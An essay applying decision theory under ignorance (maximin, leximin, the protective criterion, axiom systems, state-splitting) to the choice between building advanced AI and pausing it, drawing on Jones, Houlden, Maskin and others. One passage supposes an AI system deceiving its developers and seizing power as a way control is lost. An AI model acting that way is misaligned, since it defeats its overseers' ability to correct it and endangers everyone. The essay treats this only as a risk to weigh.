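In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In his simplest model, society uses advanced AI for *T* years and then shuts it off. Consumption per person grows at rate *g* while the AI runs, reaching *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. Jones looks for the *T* that maximizes expected welfare.

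One more year of AI adds growth of *g* and a chance *δ* of losing everything, so the best stopping point is where *v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*. Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

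Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. It is then worth running until the ratio reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter called *γ* (gamma):

| *γ* | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
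| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, then *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, and the best choice in all three cases is not to use the AI. Jones stresses that both risk figures are made up for illustration, but the exercise shows how sensitive the answer is to the yearly risk and *γ*. When *γ* is 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none. At a yearly risk of 1%, raising *γ* from 1 to 2 shortens the 40 years to 4.5.

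When *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount of welfare, so wealth alone cannot justify much risk. But Jones finds that if AI also reduces mortality, people may rationally accept large risks of extinction, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life. His model and Bostrom's therefore share the crucial assumption that, for people now alive, the strongest argument against delay comes from medicine.

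Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds to Jones's simple model a six-month pause in which safety improves. The economy grows by 2% a year during the pause and by 30% a year once the AI runs. The pause cuts the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases Houlden tries, the pause lowers welfare slightly, because it postpones the benefits of growth. It helps only when extra consumption loses its value fairly slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. However, the gains reach 3.27% of the value of the future, while typical losses are around 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but reported in 2025 that an error in the code had affected those results. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile for certain parameter values.

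Counting only living people does not always favor haste. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI will be built and estimates how much spending on safety is justified. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Allowing for uncertainty about how effective the spending would be, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. A pause is another way to seek safety, using time instead of money, but the model does not provide a way to convert 1% of GDP into months of delay.

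### The candidates in the running table

Suppose that in state 3 AI averts the other hazard, but its owners use it to set up a lasting dictatorship, worth 3. Building's sorted list changes from (0, 0, 10, 10) to (0, 0, 3, 10). Pausing still has (0, 0, 6, 6), so pausing now ranks higher under leximin.

Suppose also that in state 4 the pause leads to permanent stagnation, worth 2. The pause's list becomes (0, 0, 2, 6), and leximin again ranks building higher, because building's 3 is better than the pause's 2. Each reversal comes from a single cell of the table. The other surviving futures could be far better or somewhat worse without changing the ranking.

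| Assumption | Build, sorted | Pause, sorted | Leximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 6, 6 | Build |
| Building brings dictatorship (3) in state 3 | 0, 0, 3, 10 | 0, 0, 6, 6 | Pause |
| The same, and pausing brings stagnation (2) in state 4 | 0, 0, 3, 10 | 0, 0, 2, 6 | Build |
| The same, but stagnation is worth 4 | 0, 0, 3, 10 | 0, 0, 4, 6 | Pause |
| Both lead to dictatorship (3), building in state 3 and pausing in state 4 | 0, 0, 3, 10 | 0, 0, 3, 6 | Build |
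| Original table, but uncontrolled AI spares people (1) in state 2 | 0, 1, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 6, 6 | Build |
| Original table, but a secret project causes extinction during a pause in state 2 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 6 | Build |

Survival without control can only occur where AI is uncontrollable, so it replaces one of building's extinctions. Leximin then favors building on the second entry in the list, as long as survival without control has any value above 0. If uncontrolled AI also spared people in state 1, building would never be fatal and maximin alone would favor it. A rule designed for caution could therefore choose building even when the chooser expects humanity to lose control of its future permanently in half the states.

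### Which rankings people dispute

Several of the verdicts depend on whether stagnation is worse than dictatorship. Someone who cares most about freedom from oppression will probably rank dictatorship as worse, while someone who cares most about what humanity could become may think the two almost equally bad if both last forever. But a stagnant society that could change course in a century would rank well above a regime that nobody could ever remove. How long each would last depends partly on facts, such as whether AI could replace the soldiers and officials rulers depend on, and whether governments would respect a treaty's end date.

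People also disagree about whether a dictatorship that grew out of enforcing a pause would be as bad as an AI-run one. It would have no superintelligence to keep it in power, which might make it easier to overthrow, but a worldwide ban would leave no free country to help its opponents. If the enforcement regime were even slightly better than the AI-run one, say 3.1 against 3, leximin would choose pausing in the fifth row of the table.

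Whether pausing leads to secret development depends on what rival governments believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models each state's choice as a response to its rival's policy. Pausing is a state's best response when the risk of catastrophe exceeds a threshold, which varies with the capability gap between the two states. If the risk exceeded both states' thresholds, they would not need a treaty to make them stop. Evidence that persuaded both governments of the danger would therefore make covert projects less likely, as would reliable inspections of large data centers. If only one government were persuaded, its pause could give the other the lead.

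Some people doubt that anyone can rank these futures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses an objection from Fearon, who asks how we can define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Its reply is that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it helps less with leximin, which requires ranking life under an uncontrolled superintelligence against life under a dictator. Someone in 1800 who accepted that invisible agents might cause epidemics still could not have ranked smallpox against anthrax as a weapon.

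## Which axioms single out maximin and leximin

Maximin, leximin, the protective criterion and set-based leximin rank some pairs of options differently, so anyone who wants to use one of them needs a reason to prefer it to the others. One way to find a reason is to compare their results on examples such as the guarded pause. Another is to state general conditions that a good rule should meet, called axioms, and work out which rules meet all of them. If only one rule does, the axioms "characterize" it, and anyone who rejects that rule must reject at least one of the axioms.

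How much such a theorem proves depends on its axioms. Some are plausible requirements for any rational chooser, but others only describe a cautious chooser or reflect how little the chooser knows. In the formulas below, *a* ≽ *b* means that option *a* is at least as good as option *b*, *a* ≻ *b* means that *a* is better, and *a* ~ *b* means that they are equally good.

### Ordering, dominance and symmetry

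Ordering requires the ranking to be complete (for any two options, *a* ≽ *b* or *b* ≽ *a*) and transitive (if *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c*). The ranking of two options also must not depend on what else is on offer. Maskin derives all this from two conditions on choices. An option chosen from a menu must still be chosen when other options are removed. And if two options are both acceptable on a menu, then when options are added, either both must remain acceptable or neither. Minimax regret violates Ordering because a third option can change how much the chooser would regret taking either of the others. Transitivity seems to be a requirement of rationality. Completeness is less clearly one, since someone may have no view about which of two terrible futures is worse.

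Dominance axioms compare options state by state. Strict dominance requires *a* ≻ *b* whenever *a*(*s*) > *b*(*s*) in every state *s*. Weak dominance requires *a* ≽ *b* whenever *a*(*s*) ≥ *b*(*s*) in every state. Admissibility, the most demanding of the three, requires *a* ≻ *b* whenever *a*(*s*) ≥ *b*(*s*) in every state and *a*(*s*) > *b*(*s*) in at least one. Maximin satisfies the first two but not admissibility. It ranks the guarded pause, (0, 6, 6, 6), and the ordinary pause, (0, 6, 0, 6), equally, although the guarded pause saves humanity in one more state and is never worse.

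Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, defends admissibility on the obvious ground that the better option has at least one advantage and no disadvantage. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, are more tolerant of dominated options. They distinguish rational choice, meant to find the best option, from cautious choice, meant to avoid disaster. When there are infinitely many states, maximin can even violate strict dominance. In their example, options and states are whole numbers, and option *a* has value arctan(*a* − *s*) in state *s*. Option 2 is better than option 1 in every state, but the values of both get arbitrarily close to −π/2, so maximin ties them. Mosquera and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but caution gives no reason to refuse an improvement that has no disadvantage in any state, because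 accepting it can't bring disaster closer.

Under Symmetry, the names of the states don't matter. If π is any rearrangement of the states, then *a* ≽ *b* exactly when *a*∘π ≽ *b*∘π, where *a*∘π gives in state *s* what *a* gives in state π(*s*). Together with ordering, this makes an option exactly as good as any rearrangement of its outcomes. Suppose *a*′ is *a* with the outcomes of two states swapped, and suppose *a* ≻ *a*′. Swapping the names of the two states turns each option into the other, so *a*′ ≻ *a*, which contradicts *a* ≻ *a*′. Any longer rearrangement is a series of swaps, so the result holds for it too.

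The justification for symmetry is ignorance, not caution. A chooser with no idea which of two states is likelier has no reason to care which of them brings the better outcome. Gustafsson argues that this doesn't amount to assigning the states equal probabilities, because maximin also satisfies symmetry and doesn't treat states as equally likely in general. The axiom loses its appeal as soon as the chooser knows a little about likelihood. Alcalde-Unzu, Arlegi and Ballester (2012), in *Uncertainty with ordinal likelihood information*, study choosers who can rank an option's outcomes by likelihood but can't assign them probabilities. For such a chooser, moving a better outcome into a likelier position improves the option, whereas symmetry implies that the option is no better than before.

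Ordering, admissibility and symmetry are enough to settle the original table. The pause has outcomes (0, 6, 0, 6). Swapping states 2 and 3 gives (0, 0, 6, 6), which symmetry makes equally good. Building gives (0, 0, 10, 10), which is never worse than this and is better in two states, so building must rank above pausing. Every rule that satisfies the three axioms, including leximin, gives this ranking, however bold or cautious the rule is. Someone who thinks that caution favors the pause here must reject one of the axioms. Symmetry is the natural one to reject, because it requires treating a world in which only AI is deadly as interchangeable with a world in which only the other hazard is.

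The further axioms behind leximin matter when each sorted list is better than the other at some position. This happens if building leads to dictatorship in state 3, which makes the lists (0, 0, 3, 10) for building and (0, 0, 6, 6) for pausing.

### Merging duplicate states conflicts with admissibility

Suppose we divide state 4 in two according to whether it rains tomorrow. Building and pausing each have the same outcome in both halves, so the division seems irrelevant. The axiom called merging of duplicate states makes such divisions irrelevant. If *a*(*s*) = *a*(*s*′) and *b*(*s*) = *b*(*s*′), then deleting *s*′ does not change how *a* and *b* compare.

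Maskin thinks this axiom captures complete ignorance better than any other, and Congar and Merlin (2009), in *A Characterization of the Maximin Rule in the Context of Voting*, call it the field's "hallmark axiom". They apply it to elections, where a duplicate state becomes a voter with the same preferences as another voter. They suggest that ignoring such voters makes sense if the aim is to find a compromise or protect a minority opinion. That defense doesn't apply to states, which have no opinions to protect. The argument for states is that a chooser who knows nothing about likelihoods has no reason to give two halves of a state more weight than the whole.

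Plausible as it is, merging can't be combined with ordering, symmetry and admissibility. Three options are enough to show this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Options *a* and *c* each have the same outcome in states 1 and 2, so merging those states reduces the options to (0, 1) and (1, 0). These are equally good by symmetry, so *a* ~ *c*. Option *c* is *b* with the outcomes of states 1 and 3 swapped, so *c* ~ *b*. By transitivity, *a* ~ *b*. But *b* is better than *a* in state 2 and equal elsewhere, so admissibility requires *b* ≻ *a*. If 0 stands for extinction, the first three axioms imply that an option fatal in two states is as good as one fatal in only one of them.

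Gustafsson gives a proof with the same structure, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) derives the same conflict in a slightly different way. Gustafsson starts from Ken Binmore's axioms and concludes that merging should be rejected, whereas Binmore considers merging indispensable and requires only strict dominance. Gustafsson has the better case, because merging is compelling only if no way of dividing up the possibilities is more natural than another, while the argument for admissibility holds however we divide them.

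Choosers who keep merging can require only weak dominance, and the same steps then show that (*m*, *m*, *M*) ~ (*m*, *M*, *M*) for any worst outcome *m* and best outcome *M*. An option (*m*, *n*, *M*) with *n* in between is at least as good as the first of these and no better than the second, so it is exactly as good as both, whatever *n* is. The full theorem, which Leonid Hurwicz first proved in 1951 and Kenneth Arrow later helped to simplify, covers any finite number of states. A rule satisfies ordering, weak dominance, symmetry and merging if and only if it compares options by their worst and best outcomes alone and ranks *a* at least as high as *b* whenever *a*'s worst and best outcomes are each at least as good as *b*'s.

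Maximin is one such rule. Another is the Hurwicz criterion, which scores an option as α*M* + (1 − α)*m*, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the chooser's optimism. *Choice under complete uncertainty* (Pattanaik, Xu and Bossert, 2000) characterizes the min-max rule, which compares worst outcomes first and uses best outcomes to break ties. All rules in this family rank building at least as high as pausing, because the worst outcomes are equal and building has the better best outcome. None of them can rank the guarded pause above the ordinary one, since both have a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 6. Full merging therefore allows maximin a tie-breaker, but only one based on the best outcome.

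### From best and worst outcomes to maximin

Getting from this family to maximin requires axioms that stop the best outcome from counting. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) used continuity and convexity. Continuity means that if the options *a*ₖ approach *a* and the options *b*ₖ approach *b* in every state, and *a*ₖ ≽ *b*ₖ for every *k*, then *a* ≽ *b*. Convexity means that if *a* ~ *b*, then ½*a* + ½*b*, the option whose outcome in each state is halfway between theirs, is at least as good as either.

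Milnor's theorem is that maximin is the only rule satisfying ordering, strict dominance, symmetry, merging, continuity and convexity. Symmetry makes (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) equally good, and convexity makes the option halfway between them, (0, 5, 5), at least as good as either. Since only the worst and best outcomes matter, a best outcome of 5 is at least as good as a best outcome of 10 when the worst is 0. Repeating the step lowers the best outcome to 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. By continuity, an option that gives 0 in every state is then at least as good as one that gives 0 in some states and 10 in others. By weak dominance it is no better, so the best outcome doesn't affect the ranking.

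Convexity describes caution, and a bolder chooser could reasonably prefer a chance of 10 to a chance of 5. The axiom also requires a scale on which "halfway" means something, and the usual way to construct one is to ask people about lotteries with known probabilities. Maskin finds it a bit odd to rely on such lotteries in a theory that rejects using probabilities.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's theorem also tacitly assumes that every outcome is possible in every state. If the outcomes in some states are always lower than in all the others, Milnor's axioms allow a chooser to ignore those bad states. This exception does not cover state 1 of the running table, where everyone dies regardless, because extinction is possible in other states too, so the outcomes in state 1 are not always lower.

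Maskin's own characterization of maximin, Theorem 15, replaces convexity with ordinality and weak pessimism. Under ordinality, only the order of outcomes matters: for any strictly increasing function φ applied to each outcome, *a* ≽ *b* exactly when φ(*a*) ≽ φ(*b*). Weak pessimism requires at least one pair of options with *a* ≻ *b* even though the best outcome of *a* is worse than the best outcome of *b*, so the chooser does not always go by the best outcome.

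Ordinality makes this seemingly mild caution extreme. Suppose the chooser prefers a guaranteed 6 to an option that gives 0 or 10. Let φ map 6 to 0.1 and 10 to 1,000 and leave 0 unchanged. The chooser must then prefer a guaranteed 0.1 to an option that gives 0 or 1,000. In the same way, one such preference forces the chooser to always take the option with the better worst outcome. If the worst outcomes are equal, raising either one by any amount would make that option win, so by continuity the options tie.

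Ordinality is a reasonable axiom for a chooser who can only rank outcomes, but it is not a requirement of rationality or a description of caution. It fits badly with the usual reason for being cautious about extinction, which is that extinction is much worse than the other outcomes. A rule that satisfies ordinality cannot take account of how much worse it is, because the rule uses only the ranking.

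### The axioms that lead to leximin

Under separability, states in which two options have equal outcomes don't affect their ranking. If *a*(*s*) = *b*(*s*) for every state *s* in a set *T*, then *a* ≽ *b* exactly when *a* is at least as good as *b* on the remaining states.

Maximin violates separability. If only states 2 and 4 were possible, pausing would give (6, 6) and building (0, 10), so maximin would rank pausing higher. If we add state 1, where everyone dies either way, both worst outcomes are 0 and maximin ranks the options equally, even though pausing would still prevent the catastrophe that building risks. Leximin compares (0, 6, 6) with (0, 0, 10) and still ranks pausing higher. Since the choice makes no difference if state 1 is the actual one, there is a good case that rationality requires separability.

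Maskin proves in Theorem 11 that a rule satisfying ordering, admissibility, symmetry, separability, ordinality and weak pessimism must be leximin if there are infinitely many outcome levels. His proof treats each state as a person, which turns the problem into one that d'Aspremont and Gevers had already solved in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977). Admissibility becomes the strong Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it helps someone and hurts nobody. Symmetry becomes anonymity, and separability becomes the rule that people who are indifferent don't affect the decision. Under ordinality, a planner can say who is better off than whom, but not who would gain more.

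In terms of states, the core of the proof concerns two options that differ in only two states. Separability lets us ignore the others. Suppose one option gives the moderate outcomes (2, 3) and the other gives the extremes (1, 4). Ordinality requires the chooser to rank every pair of options whose four outcomes fall in the same order the same way. If (2, 3) and (1, 4) were equally good, (1.5, 3) would also be as good as (1, 4), and therefore as good as (2, 3), which dominates it. So the chooser must either always prefer the moderate outcomes or always prefer the extremes. Always preferring the extremes leads to leximax, which works like leximin but starts from the best outcomes, and weak pessimism rules that out.

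With more states, repeated steps of this kind let one bad outcome outweigh any number of good ones:

(0, 10, 10) ≺ (0.3, 0.9, 10) ≺ (0.6, 0.9, 0.9) ≺ (1, 1, 1).

The first two steps each replace extreme outcomes with moderate ones in two states, and the last improves the outcome in every state. A longer chain would do the same for a million 10s. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge, much as Sen did, that this result is extreme. None of the axioms looks extreme on its own. The result comes from combining separability, which reduces a choice over many states to choices over two, with ordinality, which prevents the chooser from weighing a small loss against a large gain.

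The result needs the condition about infinitely many levels, as Maskin shows with a counterexample that has only three levels, the same number as the running table. In the table's numbers, his rule follows leximin except that it prefers (0, 10, 10) to (6, 6, 6), even when both options are given extra states in which their outcomes match. This rule satisfies all six axioms. So does adding up the 0s, 6s and 10s, because three levels give too few other patterns to compare under ordinality. The argument for leximin therefore depends on what the chooser would say about many outcomes that aren't in the table.

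Theorem 14 removes the condition by adding a weaker version of merging, which lets the chooser delete a duplicate state only if no outcome of one option is equally as good as an outcome of the other. This excludes Maskin's counterexample. The options (6, 6, 6) and (0, 10, 10) have no outcome in common, so the chooser must rank them as it ranks (6, 6) and (0, 10), where the rule follows leximin and prefers (6, 6). Leximin satisfies weak merging because two options with no common outcome always differ in their worst outcomes, so duplicate states don't affect their ranking. But weak merging never applies to building and pausing, since extinction is a possible outcome of both.

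### Continuity leads to equal weights

In Theorem 8, Maskin adds continuity to ordering, admissibility, symmetry and separability and gets a quite different rule, the principle of insufficient reason, which is the equal-probability policy that Sinn defends. Under this rule, *a* ≽ *b* exactly when the sum of *a*'s outcomes is at least as great as the sum of *b*'s.

By a theorem of Gérard Debreu, continuity and separability imply that the chooser scores each outcome and adds up the scores. Symmetry makes the scoring function *g* the same in every state, and admissibility makes it increasing. To show that *g* is a straight line, Maskin's proof also uses linearity, an axiom missing from the printed statement of his theorem. Under linearity, multiplying all outcomes by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the ranking unchanged.

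The axioms of the three rules compare as follows. "Assumed" marks axioms a theorem uses, and "holds" marks other axioms the rule satisfies.

| Axiom | Maximin (Theorem 15) | Leximin (Theorems 11 and 14) | Equal weights (Theorem 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Strict dominance | Assumed | Holds | Holds |
| Admissibility | Fails | Assumed | Assumed |
| Symmetry | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
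| Merging of duplicate states | Assumed | Fails | Fails |
| Weak merging | Holds | Assumed in Theorem 14 | Fails |
| Separability | Fails | Assumed | Assumed |
| Continuity | Assumed | Fails | Assumed |
| Linearity | Holds | Holds | Assumed |
| Ordinality | Assumed | Assumed | Fails |
| Weak pessimism | Assumed | Assumed | Holds |

Compared with maximin, leximin loses continuity and full merging but gains admissibility and separability. This exchange seems worthwhile, especially since Blume and colleagues credit Richter with the suspicion that theorists have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes how people choose. But equal weights offer the same gains and keep continuity, so a defender of leximin also has to explain why ordinality is worth more than continuity.

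The two rules disagree when building leads to dictatorship in state 3. Building's outcomes then add up to 13 and pausing's to 12, so equal weights favor building, while leximin favors pausing. If survival without advanced AI were worth 7 instead of 6, pausing's total would be 14 and equal weights would favor it too. Leximin doesn't depend on such numbers, which is an advantage if nobody can defend them.

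Continuity is also compatible with caution. Without linearity, *g* can rise steeply at the bottom of the scale and flatten towards the top. For example, taking square roots before adding gives about 4.89 for building with the dictatorship and 4.90 for pausing, so pausing wins narrowly. A more cautious chooser can use a more sharply curved function.

d'Aspremont and Gevers found the same fork in the social problem. Their axioms for leximin and for utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, conflict only over what a planner may compare. Leximin goes with comparing levels of welfare but not gains, and utilitarianism with comparing gains but not levels. They doubt that a planner who can make one kind of comparison should have to do without the other. The same doubt applies to states. Someone who can judge that life under a dictatorship is closer to extinction than to free survival is already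 comparing gaps, and has no obvious reason to accept a rule that ignores them.

A cautious chooser can also keep continuity and give up separability. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) proposes sorting an option's outcomes from worst to best and taking a weighted average, α₁*a*₁ + … + αₙ*a*ₙ, with weights that depend on position. If every weight is positive, the rule satisfies admissibility. With the dictatorship in state 3, it favors pausing as long as the weight on the third-worst outcome is more than 4/3 of the weight on the best. The post derives the rule from the axiom that if *a* ~ *b* and *a*′ ~ *b*′, then *a* + *a*′ ~ *b* + *b*′. Combined with symmetry, this axiom is stronger than intended. Symmetry gives (1, 0) ~ (0, 1), and adding (1, 0) to each side gives (2, 0) ~ (1, 1), which holds only if the weights are equal. Restricting the axiom to options that put the states in the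 same order from worst to best allows unequal weights again.

### Keeping merging by giving up ordering

The protective criterion satisfies both merging and admissibility. The three-option proof doesn't apply to it because its ties aren't transitive. It ties *a* with *c* and *c* with *b*, but when it compares *a* with *b* it drops states 1 and 3, where the two options are equal, and prefers *b*. Intransitive ties are less of a problem if a tie is only the absence of a verdict, as the example of the improved pause suggested.

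According to Blume and colleagues, Barberà and Jackson characterize both leximin and the protective criterion for outcomes measured on a scale with meaningful gaps, and Barrett and Pattanaik do the same using only the order of outcomes. In *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, Congar and Maniquet (2010) require strict preferences, but not ties, to be transitive. They also require merging, a strong form of dominance, an independence axiom from the statistician Leonard Savage, and invariance to changes of scale. Only three rules meet these requirements: the protective criterion, its bold counterpart, which they call "hazardous", and a neutral rule that prefers one option to another only if both other rules do.

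In the running table, the protective criterion leaves a tie. The hazardous rule compares the best outcomes in states 2, 3 and 4, which are 10 for building and 6 for pausing, and so selects building. The neutral rule favors neither option, because the protective and hazardous rules give different results. A chooser who insists on these axioms can therefore break the tie only by adopting the hazardous rule.

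Set-based rules satisfy merging automatically but violate admissibility, because they treat the guarded pause and the ordinary one alike. Some modest-looking axioms for sets still make only the best and worst outcomes matter, much as in the theorem of Arrow and Hurwicz. Barberà, Barrett and Pattanaik, in *On Some Axioms for Ranking Sets of Alternatives*, show that two fairly mild axioms make every set as good as the set containing only its best and worst members. Ben Larbi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from two axioms of their own.

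Pattanaik and Peleg avoid this with different axioms, which characterize set-based leximin:

- Adding an outcome that is at least as good as everything in a set, and better than something in it, improves the set. Adding one that is no better than anything in the set, and worse than something in it, makes the set worse.
- If *A* is better than *B*, it stays better when both sets gain a new outcome that is no better than anything in either.
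- If *A* and *B* have no equally good outcomes, adding the same new outcome to both leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Only the order of the outcomes matters.
- If a single certain outcome is better than *B* and better than *C*, it is better than *B* and *C* combined.

If there are at least four outcomes and no two are equally good, the last axiom follows from the others.

The caution comes from the second axiom, since leximax satisfies the other four but violates this one. The second axiom is also enough to rank building above pausing. Surviving with advanced AI, {10}, is better than surviving without it, {6}. Adding extinction to both sets must preserve that ranking, so {0, 10} is better than {0, 6}.

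## How splitting a state in two can reverse the ranking

Leximin violates the merging axiom, so its ranking can depend on how finely the chooser divides the possibilities. In state 2 of the running table, nobody can control AI and no other hazard is fatal. Humans could lose control in more than one way. A single system might deceive its developers and seize power, or governments and companies might gradually hand over decisions until nobody could take them back. Suppose the chooser lists these as two states, 2a and 2b. In both, building is fatal and pausing saves humanity.

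| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pause | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The sorted lists are now (0, 0, 0, 10, 10) for building and (0, 0, 6, 6, 6) for pausing, so leximin ranks pausing above building, reversing its earlier ranking. These are the same lists as in the earlier example that added a fifth state. If the chooser splits state 3 instead of state 2, according to whether the other hazard is a pandemic or a nuclear war, the lists are (0, 0, 10, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 0, 6, 6), and leximin ranks building above pausing. All three tables describe the same world, and neither option has become more dangerous.

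In general, if the chooser splits state 2 into *m* parts and state 3 into *n* parts, building is fatal in 1 + *m* states and pausing in 1 + *n*. Under leximin, the chooser pauses if *m* is greater than *n* and builds otherwise. Splitting state 1 or state 4 makes no difference.

Leximin's strict preferences survive every splitting of the states exactly when the protective criterion shares them. If the protective criterion prefers one option, leximin agrees however the chooser splits the states, because splitting never changes which outcomes remain after the states with equal outcomes are dropped. If the protective criterion ties two options that differ, both have the same lowest remaining outcome *v*, and each has *v* in some state where the other does better. Splitting that state often enough gives the option more *v*s than its rival, so leximin ranks it lower. Leximin's preference for the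 guarded pause over building survives every splitting. But a new description of the states can reverse any preference that leximin adds to the protective criterion, including its choice between building and the ordinary pause.

The equal-weights rule has the same weakness. In an example from Gustafsson, one option has outcomes (8, 2) and another (1, 7), with averages of 5 and 4. Splitting the second state gives (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7), which changes the averages to 4 and 5. In the running table, building's outcomes add up to 20 and pausing's to 12. Splitting state 2 in two raises pausing's total to 18, and splitting it in three raises it to 24, which reverses the ranking. If surviving with AI were worth 100 instead of 10, the reversal would take 33 parts, whereas under leximin it takes only two, however good the future with AI would be.

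Gustafsson concludes that the objection from splitting "proves too much", because every rule that satisfies admissibility and a few other plausible axioms faces it. That is a fair reply to someone who rejects equal weights on this ground and then adopts leximin. But, as Gustafsson accepts, it doesn't make either rule's verdict less arbitrary, because if the ranking depends on the list of states and the list is arbitrary, so is the ranking.

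### Rules that splitting cannot affect

Splitting a state does not affect the protective criterion, which therefore ties building and pausing in all three tables. Its ties are not transitive, as we saw with the options *a* = (0, 0, 1), *b* = (0, 1, 1) and *c* = (1, 1, 0). A chooser who treats a tie as permission to swap could exchange *b* for *c* and then *c* for *a*. If 0 stands for extinction, this chooser starts with an option that is fatal only in the first state and ends with one that is fatal in the first two.

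Splitting a state doesn't change the set-based leximin ranking, because it adds no new outcome to either option's set. Building has {0, 10} and pausing has {0, 6}, so building ranks first however the states are split. But set-based leximin violates admissibility, because it ranks the guarded pause and the ordinary one equally. Its ranking also depends on how finely the chooser distinguishes outcomes. The 10 in the table covers every future in which humanity survives with AI under control. Suppose the chooser examines state 4 more closely and notices that in some of these futures a few people control the AI and rule as dictators, which is worth only 3. Building's set becomes {0, 3, 10}, and pausing now ranks first because 6 is better than 3. If the chooser then examines pausing as closely and notices possible stagnation worth 2, the sets are {0, 3, 10} and {0, 2, 6}, and building ranks first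 again.

These changes are less arbitrary than splitting state 2, because a chooser has good reason to care whether the future is a dictatorship. But the result depends on the worst surviving future the chooser happens to distinguish, even if that future is a tiny part of what the 10 covered.

Pattanaik and Peleg mention that the chooser can recover some of the information lost in moving from states to sets by labelling each outcome with the state it occurs in and treating outcomes with different labels as different. They add that this raises conceptual problems. One is that each set then has as many members as there are states, so the rule becomes ordinary leximin again and splitting a state can reverse the ranking.

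Adding the same outcome to two sets can also reverse set-based leximin's ranking. It ranks {0, 6} above certain extinction, {0}. If both options might also lead to 10, it ranks {0, 10} above {0, 6, 10}. Ben Larbi and colleagues use a similar example to show that the rule violates one of their axioms. Under that axiom, if every outcome of one option is at least as good as every outcome of another, adding the same further outcome to both must not put the worse option ahead.

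That axiom leads to rules that use only the best and worst outcomes. To see why the 3 in {0, 3, 10} doesn't affect the ranking, start with {10} and {3, 10}. Nothing in {3, 10} is better than 10, so after adding 0 to both, {0, 10} is at least as good as {0, 3, 10}. Now start with {0, 3} and {0}. Nothing in {0, 3} is worse than 0, so after adding 10 to both, {0, 3, 10} is at least as good as {0, 10}. So {0, 10} and {0, 3, 10} are equally good, and the same argument applies to any outcome between the best and the worst.

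Other axioms for ranking sets also favor building. Kannai and Peleg (1984) required that adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, that adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse, and that adding the same new outcome to two sets never reverses a strict preference between them. Barberà and colleagues report that no complete and transitive ranking can meet all three requirements when there are six or more outcomes. Bossert and Slinko (2004), in *Relative uncertainty aversion and additively representable set rankings*, keep the first two requirements but limit the third to two cases. Either the sets share their worst outcome and the new one is better than everything in both, or they share their best outcome and the new one is worse than everything in both. Many rankings meet these weaker requirements, and all of them depend only on a set's best and worst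 outcomes. Some are much more averse to uncertainty than others, but all rank building first.

All these rules also violate admissibility. Consider two options that each give 10 in every state where they are not fatal. If one is fatal in a single state out of a thousand and the other is fatal in that state and 998 others, the rules rank them as equally good.

The next table compares the rules. In its last column, the chooser splits state 4, and building leads to dictatorship in one half.

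| Rule | Original table | State 2 split | State 3 split | Dictatorship (3) in half of state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Build | Pause | Build | Pause |
| Protective criterion | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Set-based leximin | Build | Build | Build | Pause |
| Worst outcome, then best | Build | Build | Build | Build |

### Equally fine descriptions and natural kinds

A defender of leximin would only need to require that all states be equally fine-grained, not show that one list of states is the right one. Dividing every state into the same number of parts leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, if the chooser splits each state by whether it will rain tomorrow, the number of states at each level of outcome doubles for both options.

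The original table comes from two yes-or-no questions, so it seems to meet this requirement, but a "yes" to either question raises another that a "no" doesn't, namely how people lose control of AI or which other hazard strikes. Suppose the chooser distinguishes *w* ways of losing control and *h* other hazards, and combines them in every possible way. There are then (*w* + 1)(*h* + 1) states. Building is fatal in *w*(*h* + 1) of them and pausing in *h*(*w* + 1). The difference is *w* − *h*, so leximin chooses pausing exactly when the chooser lists more ways to lose control than other hazards.

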